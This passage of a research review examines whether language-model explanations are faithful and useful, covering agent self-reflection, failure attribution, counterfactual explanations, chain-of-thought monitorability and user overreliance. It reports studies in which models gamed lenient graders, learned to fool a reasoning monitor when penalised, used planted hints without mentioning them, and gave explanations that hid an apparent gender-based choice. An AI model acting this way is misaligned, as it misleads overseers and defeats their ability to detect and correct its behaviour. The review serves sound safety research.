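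All three experiments removed the diagnosis instead of replacing it with a false one, so they show that having a diagnosis helps, but not that it has to be true. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both removal and replacement in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They studied agents, which are language models that take actions such as browsing the web. These agents kept records of past attempts, written lessons drawn from them, or both. In a system that stored only lessons, deleting the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless text made little difference.

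The agents did use the records of past attempts, since swapping these for records of unrelated tasks usually hurt performance badly. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and attribute it partly to the lessons, many of which were too vague to guide any particular action. For developers building something like Reflexion, this suggests keeping the log of each attempt as well as the model's summary of what it learned.

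The accuracy of a diagnosis should matter more when it determines where the repair is made. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) used GPT to identify which of three translation steps had gone wrong when a system turned written rules into formal logic. GPT picked the first step in 83% of cases for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, regardless of where the error was. Most of this bias came from an instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first failure. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT still carried out the repairs, more translations passed the equivalence check and each repair cost less.

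### How often the diagnosis is right

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying the agent and the step responsible for each. They were looking for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If Z(τ) is 1 when run τ fails and 0 when it succeeds, and τ′ is the same run with the mistake corrected, then a decisive error satisfies

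Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Language models then read the logs and made their own diagnoses. The best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step at fault was right 14.2% of the time, while picking a step at random would have averaged about 11.6%. The diagnoses were more reliable when added up across many failures. For the one system with enough failures to compare, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, so a developer could learn which agent to work on first without trusting any single diagnosis.

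Some of the experts' labels are also doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the cases and judged 14 uncertain, often because the system had tried several plans and each had failed for a different reason. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

Newer methods are considerably better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces the failure back through the map. It found the right step in 52.7% of the original cases and in 80.3% of 300 failures from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the creators of Who&When Pro inserted a known error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so there is little doubt about the cause.

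However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. When Deng and colleagues showed the same model the whole log and asked for the faulty step, it was right 69.7% of the time on the newer collection and 17.9% on the older one. Their full method identified the kind of error, which a developer also needs to know, in only 41.0% of the newer cases. Better diagnoses do seem to produce better repairs. When Deng and colleagues added theirs to an existing method that rewrites an agent's written skills, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points over the original method.

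Ma and colleagues test each diagnosis instead of using the labels. Their program edits the plan or message at the suspected step, leaves everything before it unchanged, and reruns the system from there. Success supports the diagnosis, while failure counts against it only if the agents carried out the change. The edits turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another, and the reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the diagnoses.

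They also found that several different edits could each make the same failed run succeed. A successful rerun is therefore good evidence that the edit works, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis behind it is correct. The edit may have let the agents avoid the real problem, or the rerun may have succeeded by chance.

### A false diagnosis that works

Melcer and colleagues traced one of their most successful prompts to a mistake. The model had answered "unknown" to every question in a batch of liar puzzles. In this version of the loop, a second model acted as critic, and it labeled all three characters in one puzzle as truthful, although there was no way to determine whether one of them was. The loop then added a forceful warning against accepting "unknown" too soon, on the grounds that the puzzles always have definite answers. They don't, but the model's "unknown" answers were usually wrong,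 so the warning raised its accuracy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on the scoring method. Suppose the model solves half of the solvable puzzles and answers "unknown" to everything else. After the false diagnosis, the revised prompt forbids "unknown", and the model solves 90% of the solvable puzzles but makes up an answer to every unsolvable one. The developer could score the two prompts against an answer key, or use a critic that follows the diagnosis, rejecting every "unknown" and accepting any definite answer.

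| 100 puzzles | Prompt | Correct by the answer key | Correct according to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 solvable | Original | 60 | 40 |
| 80 solvable | Revised | 72 | 100 |
| 40 solvable | Original | 80 | 20 |
| 40 solvable | Revised | 36 | 100 |

A developer with an answer key keeps the revised prompt when most puzzles are solvable and rejects it when most are not, even though the diagnosis is equally false in both cases. The critic would approve the revised prompt both times, because its scores rest on the same false assumption as the diagnosis. A developer without an answer key would therefore see a perfect score on the second set while the true score fell from 80 to 36. Even a developer with a key would choose the wrong prompt if they based the choice on the first set and users then sent puzzles like the second.

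A model that has to check its own work without outside feedback may not even propose a change. In *ReFlect* (2026), two models paused during long tasks to review their own reasoning. More than 90% of their reviews were stock statements that all was well, and the reviews changed an answer in one of 60 runs for one model and none of 60 for the other.

A real score offers limited protection if it is too noisy or measures the wrong thing. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* also describes a loop that accepted a worse, wordier prompt because its acceptance test had too little statistical power to detect the harm. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score to reward wrong answers, the loop found a prompt containing irrelevant trivia about honey and dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

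### The smallest change that would flip an answer

A person affected by a model's decision often wants to know what would change it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. His doctor asks what would make the model predict a low risk, and it replies that a pressure of 110 would. This is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering 110 instead of 135.

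The researchers did this systematically with seven models and three kinds of prediction: whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, such as age and education, so they could ask a model about every possible combination and find the nearest one that really changed its answer. They then asked the model to suggest a change itself and tested the suggestion in a new conversation. For suggestions that worked, they measured how far the model had overshot:

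excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

Here z is the original case, z′ is the model's suggestion, and z* is the nearest case that changes the answer. The distance between two cases is d, on a scale where 1 is the full width of the dataset.

When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the suggestions nearly always worked but were far too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but overshot by an average of 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked how a cheaper house could pass $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A change that large reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's answer flips.

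When researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task. Random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording.

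Suggesting too small a change does the most damage to someone seeking a different outcome. A patient might work for months to lower his blood pressure to the suggested figure, only for the model to make the same prediction. A larger change than necessary will work, but he may give up on it when a smaller one would have been enough.

It is safer to ask the model about the altered case directly, in a new conversation, and to try several values. This requires access to the model, which a patient or loan applicant may not have, and it becomes laborious when a case has dozens of features. It also shows only which changes alter the model's prediction, and those changes may do nothing for the patient's heart. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, although the more capable of the seven models had no clear advantage.

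### Training explanations to match behaviour

Developers can also try to make the explanations more accurate. One approach, which Jia and colleagues call counterfactual simulation training, addresses the kind of error that Mayne and colleagues found. It rewards a chain of thought that helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first will answer altered versions of the question. As with the loan model, the choice of altered cases matters. An explanation that cites the wrong factor will still earn a high reward unless some cases break the usual correlation between that factor and the real one. Even then, a high reward would not show that the chain of thought had produced the answer.

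Jia and colleagues' method needs no simulator. It changes how the model learns from its attempts so that training favours answers that depend on the written reasoning, for example by preventing the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during each training update. They trained models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on arithmetic with hints, on faulty code that the model could "repair" by memorising the tests, and on mathematics. The trained models mentioned shortcuts and cheating more openly, and in some settings wrong hints misled them less often. If a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning, it should be easier to steer by editing that reasoning, but the researchers measured only faithfulness and task performance, not whether people could correct errors this way.

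Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward reasoning that is informative about the output. For each question *x*, the model produces 16 chains of thought, each with an output. The reward for chain *z* and its output *o* is based on

log *p*(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log [average over all 16 chains *z*ₖ of *p*(*o* | *z*ₖ, *x*)]

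This score is high when the output is likely after its own chain of thought but unlikely after the others. Generic reasoning that could precede any output adds nothing to the score. The method doesn't need labels showing which outputs are honest.

The test used three tasks that models could cheat at. In one, a model could pass by writing code that worked only for the two tests it had seen. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checked only that the result was valid Lean, so a meaningless statement could pass. A second model read the reasoning and tried to identify cheating.

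On the mathematics and Lean tasks, ordinary training for a high score was enough to make the reasoning misleading. The models wrote what looked like a genuine solution, then gave an output that exploited the grader. Penalising the model whenever the monitor suspected cheating made the problem worse on all three tasks, because the model learned to fool the monitor. Adding the new reward kept the monitor accurate. The model stopped cheating on the coding task, never started on the mathematics task, and cheated less on the Lean task. A separate model rated how completely the reasoning accounted for the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the coding task, the rating rose from 0.81 with ordinary training to 2.60 with the new reward.

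These results concern whether the reasoning reveals what the model is about to do. They don't establish that it gives the real reasons, and Anwar and colleagues note that a post-hoc explanation, or a passage copied from the output, can also reveal what the model will do. To see whether a model would exploit this, they trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it what the grader rewarded. They found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of responses, and conclude that current models do not seem to do so. But when the prompt said that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. Repeating the answer makes it easier to predict but doesn't help the reader find out why the model chose it.

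## Tests of whether explanations let an observer predict or detect behaviour

A developer can act on an explanation and see whether the model improves. Most other readers cannot change the model, but they want to know what it will do with the next case or whether it cheated on this one. Researchers test prediction by asking an observer to guess model answers that the observer has not seen. They test detection by asking an observer to separate runs in which the model did something unwanted from innocent runs. The observer is usually another language model because it can make thousands of guesses cheaply.

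### Measuring the gain in prediction

In a test of counterfactual simulatability, a model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then alter the question, put the new version to the model separately, and ask an observer to predict the model's new answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2023, using altered questions written by language models. They scored only the predictions that observers made after seeing an explanation. An observer who gets 79% right in such a test might have done just as well from the original question and answer alone.

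Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had each observer predict twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The largest possible gain was 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which means the explanation removed 30% of the observer's mistakes. If the observer had started at 0.90, the same gain of 0.09 would give an NSG of 90%. A negative NSG means the explanation made the predictions worse.

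The result depends heavily on how researchers alter the questions. In an example from Chen's work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. An observer can't use this to predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Changing one detail at a time can also produce people who could not exist, such as a cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

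Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by taking most of their altered cases from existing datasets. They paired each case with another that differed in no more than two features, such as a similar patient who was ten years older. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and a seventh consisted of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers. They used 7,000 pairs of questions to test 18 models, with five models acting as observers.

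Correlated features can change together in these pairs, so an explanation that cites income instead of postcode, like the loan model's, could still receive some credit.

### How much the explanations helped

Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the observers' average accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. Even with the best explanations, observers still made nearly two thirds as many mistakes as they did without them.

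Some of those mistakes were unavoidable, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, but this randomness doesn't account for all of them. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two of the models and found that an observer who always predicted the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual NSG with the explanations was 36% and 35%, respectively.

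Larger models did not reliably give more informative explanations. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest. But Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%.

The subject made more difference. Averaged over the models, NSG was 43% for diabetes and 6% for the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 34% overall and −30% on the dilemmas, so an observer would have predicted its moral choices better without reading its explanations. A hospital or bank that wants to rely on explanations needs to test them on the kind of cases it handles. The altered cases need to be close to the originals, because NSG fell as they became less similar.

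The size of the improvement also depended on the observer. With explanations, the accuracy of the weakest observer, Qwen3-32B, rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, which removed about 34% of its mistakes. The accuracy of the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 79.4% to 84.2% on a smaller sample, which removed about 23%. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate without explanations than Qwen3-32B was with them. Someone who already understands how these models tend to judge a case should expect an explanation to help less.

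All five observers often predicted that the altered case would change the model's answer when it did not. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of the pairs where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations cut that to 20%. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit of explanations. But part of the gain may arise because any text that makes the first answer sound well grounded could persuade an observer to expect the same answer again, whether or not the text gives the model's real criteria.

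Being able to predict a model's answer also doesn't show that the answer is correct. GPT-5.2 was right about 67% of the time on the six datasets with known answers, so an observer who predicted its answers perfectly would have predicted its errors too. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved predictions by 16.8 points when it claimed high confidence and by 8.9 points when it claimed medium confidence. Across all the models, however, high-confidence answers were correct about as often (57%) as medium-confidence answers (58%).

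### A misleading explanation in a traffic dilemma

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. Among the ten models for which they give figures, this happened in about 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15% for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The label is a little harsh, because all five observers might also have been wrong without the explanation.

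One of the GPT-5.2 cases does deserve the label. In it, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If the car continues ahead, it will hit a concrete barrier and kill the four people inside: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it will kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal.

GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead. Its explanation was that four people would die either way, but swerving meant deliberately steering into pedestrians who had not been in the car's path. Its other reasons were that staying on course is generally better than swerving when the brakes have failed, and that a car should not choose to hit pedestrians, even ones crossing illegally, when it could hit a barrier instead.

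The altered version swapped the genders, so the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Nothing in the explanation depended on gender, and all five observers predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue ahead again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also continued ahead in the original version and swerved in the altered one. It had explained its first choice by a principle of not actively harming people.

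In both versions, the models' choices killed the men and spared the women. The simplest account is that the models chose by gender and left this out of their explanations. This isn't proven, because each model answered each version only once, and a model with no strong preference might choose differently on another run. But chance is a less likely explanation because two models from different companies switched in the same direction. Asking each model both questions thirty times would be an easy way to test this.

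This explanation is worse than a vague one. Its clear rule excludes what the model did next, so a reader has good reason to be confident in the wrong prediction.

In the income questions, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation 1.6 times as likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not make one more likely. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble putting relevant considerations into words, and were not concealing social bias. That is a fair reading of the averages, but individual explanations can still conceal bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000, mainly because of her occupation. It made the opposite prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education. Its explanation of the first prediction mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since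 both had changed, the pair doesn't show which of them affected the prediction.

### Explanations from outside models

An explanation can help an observer even if it contains no information specific to the model that wrote it. To find out how often this happens, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family. This outside model had given the same answer to the same question and was explaining its own answer, with no information about how the first model had reached its answer. The last column below shows the outside explanation's NSG as a share of the original explanation's NSG.

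| Models being predicted | NSG with own explanation | NSG with outside explanation | Outside as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues stress the difference between the first two columns, from which they conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The last column matters more for deciding what to use an explanation for. Outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the predictive value required no access to the computation that produced the answer.

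Much of the benefit of explanations from outside models probably comes from shared decision criteria. These models learned from similar text, in which chest pain is a sign of heart disease and managers earn more than clerks, so they probably weigh features similarly. The experiment strengthens this effect because it uses only outside models that gave the same answer. An explanation may also teach the observer something about the topic, such as which test results matter most for diabetes. An outside explanation can also correct observers' habit of expecting too many changes just as well as the model's own.

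If shared criteria are the main reason, outside explanations should fail when two models give the same answer for different reasons. This happened in one of the questions about staff turnover. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's main reason was that she had been there for less than two years. Claude's reasons were low pay and an entry-level job for someone of her age with a degree. In the altered version, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

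Outside explanations are therefore a good substitute on average but a poor one where a model is unusual. Those are the cases that matter to a company that is choosing between two models or suspects its model has an odd preference.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that introspection explains the remaining few points, partly because the Gemma models showed the advantage without any private reasoning to draw on. This argument is weakened by the study's design, which randomly varied whether the models gave the explanation or the answer first. When the explanation came first, it could have shaped the answer, and would then carry information about it without any introspection. In a summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues also mention that models may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

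Their claim that the explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs goes too far, because the outside models had not studied the other model's behaviour and had only happened to agree with it once. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to settling this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one version of each model on records of how changes to a prompt had altered its own behaviour, and another version on the same kind of records about the other model. The versions trained on the other model's records predicted that model's behaviour as well as it predicted its own. The test used yes-or-no predictions and small models, so larger models may still have private insight that shows up in written explanations. But an outsider with a good record of a model's past behaviour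 may need nothing else to predict what it will do.

### Behaviour that is harder to guess

Readers can guess most of a model's criteria for heart disease and income in advance. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for behaviour that would surprise people. They built a system that searches a model's responses, mostly to prompts from real users, for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a random-number function. Its explanation gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had evidently led the model to skip the arithmetic.

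The researchers turned these experiments into claims that an edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, since the system had selected each one for testing.

They then trained models to explain their own behaviour, using the explanations that the system had written after its experiments. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Strong observers again had less to gain from explanations.

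Tools that describe a model's internal activity in words did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools, and it predicted the effects of edits no better with any of them than it did from the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two. For one tool, only 0.6% of the true claims came with a statement that one had caused the other. An observer needs that link to make a prediction, so a description can come directly from the model's computation and still be of little use for predicting what the model will do.

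Training models to judge the claims themselves was more successful. It greatly improved their predictions, including on kinds of prompt the training had not covered, but only to about the level Opus 4.8 reached by reading the conversation. Explanations are most useful for prediction when the reader can't run the edited prompt or doesn't know which edit to try.

### When the observer is a person

Unlike the studies described so far, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used people as well as models as observers. Hong and Roth altered yes-or-no general-knowledge questions in seven ways. Language models made some of the changes, and others followed fixed rules, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

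| Volunteers' predictions of GPT-4 | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, and corresponds to an NSG of only 5%. The volunteers' confidence rose far more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve prediction for people as well as for models, but the human result is too weak to support that claim about people.

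The volunteers' notes show how an explanation can help or mislead. For a question about free school lunches, GPT-4's explanation mentioned a national programme that provides them to eligible pupils. A volunteer applied that criterion to the altered question and correctly predicted GPT-4's answer. In another explanation, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

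The models acting as observers gained much more, about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. Part of that gain may come from a greater willingness to guess. Before seeing any explanation, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one type of question, which is below the 50% expected by chance and suggests that declining to answer counted as an error. The models were also poor stand-ins for people, since their predictions matched the volunteers' about 60% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. The NSG of 11% to 37% that Mayne and colleagues found is therefore good evidence about how much explanations help another language model, but only weak evidence about how much they help people.

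### Explaining before or after the answer

Hong and Roth found that chains of thought were no better than post-hoc explanations at helping an observer predict what a model will do. Chains of thought improved the weaker observer's accuracy by 30.2 points, and post-hoc explanations improved it by 31.5. For the stronger observer, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user were more informative than their private reasoning. The private reasoning was more than five times as long, which may have made the useful part harder to find.

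But Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, got a very different result on a different task. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage, and an observer predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

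| What the observer read | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 | 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The influential sentence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The difference most likely arose because the follow-up question concerned the same passage. A chain of thought that goes through the passage may happen to include the facts needed for the next question, while a short justification includes only those needed for the first. In one of the printed examples, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already included the fact that the passage did not mention such an office, which gives the observer more information about the passage than about the model.

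Hong and Roth tested this by giving the observer one model's chain of thought to predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the gain therefore remained when the observer predicted a different model. This is a smaller share than Mayne and colleagues found, but it again shows that most of the useful information was about the task.

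The second and last rows of the table suggest that more plausible-sounding explanations can be less useful. To find the influential sentence, the researchers changed parts of the input and recorded how the output changed. They inserted that sentence into a stiff template stating that the model mainly relied on it. This helped far more than the models' own fluent post-hoc explanations. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence in smoother prose, most of the benefit disappeared, probably because a summary is less informative than the sentence itself.

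### Detecting the use of a planted clue

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct can be far more effective than watching only its actions and final output. In August 2025, METR asked whether an observer could spot a model's use of a hint despite the many omissions in hint tests, which seem to make such monitoring hopeless.

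METR wrote mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so that a lucky guess was unlikely, and kept those that a model failed in all ten attempts. It then added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the model had to work out. For comparison, METR collected runs without clues on problems that the model could sometimes solve. The detector, OpenAI's o3, saw the problem and the model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue, and had to decide whether the model had really solved the problem.

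The detector identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue. It correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the runs without a clue (its specificity). Even for the simplest clues, which the models often used without mentioning them, it identified about 99% of the runs in which a model had used one.

An example invented by METR shows how unfaithful reasoning can help a reader detect that a model used a clue. The model is given a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. It tries the problem and fails, then writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. This reasoning fails a strict test of faithfulness because it gives a false account of where the numbers came from and never mentions the clue, but no attentive reader would think that the model had solved the problem.

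Clues that needed decoding were even harder for the model to use silently. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not interpret the clue without writing something down. Only three plausibly contained neither a mention of the clue nor the steps for decoding it. This is what nostalgebraist's argument about multi-step reasoning predicts.

Two features of the design probably made detection easier. The model could not solve the problems used in the runs with clues but could solve those used in the runs without, so the detector may have learned to recognise reasoning that gets nowhere and then arrives at the right answer. A model that copies an answer it could have worked out might leave less evidence. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR's results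 therefore show that the reasoning can contain enough information for detection, but not how often it will in ordinary use.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even with scores this high, a detector's value depends on how common the misconduct is. Suppose a model uses a forbidden clue in one run out of 100 and the detector checks 10,000 runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs with a clue | 99 | 1 |
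| 9,900 runs without a clue | 376 | 9,524 |

The detector raises about 475 alarms, of which 99 are true:

P(clue | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.993) / (0.01 × 0.993 + 0.99 × 0.038) ≈ 0.21

Only about a fifth of the alarms are true, because there are so many innocent runs that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If one run in 1,000 were a real case, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be true.

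The detector is still very useful for deciding what to investigate, but this makes it unsuitable for automatic punishment, such as shutting a model down at every alarm. A person who reviewed the 475 alarms would find nearly all the misconduct while reading less than 5% of the runs. The absence of an alarm is also strong evidence here that a run contains no clue, since fewer than one in 10,000 of the cleared runs would contain one.

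When misconduct is rare, the share of alarms that are true depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. On the runs METR used to develop the detector, only 0.05% of innocent cases caused an alarm. At that rate, about 95% of the alarms in the example would be true. On new and more varied prompts, the false-alarm rate rose to 3.8%, while the share of clue runs the detector caught hardly changed. An organisation that plans to use such a detector should therefore measure false alarms on its own ordinary traffic, which it can do without examples of misconduct if it has runs it knows to be innocent.

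Later work suggests that detection is becoming less reliable. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening in new models, some faster than the institute had expected.

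## User studies of trust, checking and overreliance

People usually read a model's explanation to decide whether to accept its answer. An explanation helps if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it only makes every answer more convincing, people accept more of the wrong ones too, which is overreliance. A study can separate these effects only if it reports results separately for the model's right and wrong answers. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), for example, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone, and their accuracy was 29% higher when they could read a language model's explanations. Volunteers who copied a model that was usually right would also have improved, so this average doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

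In most of the recent experiments, researchers chose an answer and had a model write an explanation defending it, so the explanation can't describe how a model reached that answer. The experiments are a good test of how plausible explanations affect readers, but they can't show whether faithful ones would have helped those readers more.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question came with a response from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with a paragraph of explanation, and half came with links to sources, with every combination of the three included. The table shows how often participants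 gave the same answer as the assistant.

| What the assistant gave | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

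Explanations also made people feel they knew enough. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without sources or an explanation, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. Adding an explanation reduced this to 27.6% and raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. Hong and Roth's volunteers, who were predicting GPT-4's answers, also gained much more confidence than accuracy.

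Whether an explanation is worth adding depends on how often the assistant is right. Let *p* be that share. If people already have sources, the figures in the table imply that adding an explanation changes their accuracy, in percentage points, by

6.5*p* − 8.7(1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is above about 0.57. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the explanation would add about 5 points and bring people's accuracy to 74%. But they could have scored 90% by accepting every answer, so the explanation would help mainly by making them defer more. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a better assistant and less misleading questions, which they might not.

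The sources were real and mostly accurate, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases. They gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, ChatGPT answered yes, then gave the country's population as 213 million out of roughly 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions plausibly lowered acceptance, but they arose by chance in ChatGPT's text and were not controlled by the researchers, so the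 three questions may simply have been easier to get right.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

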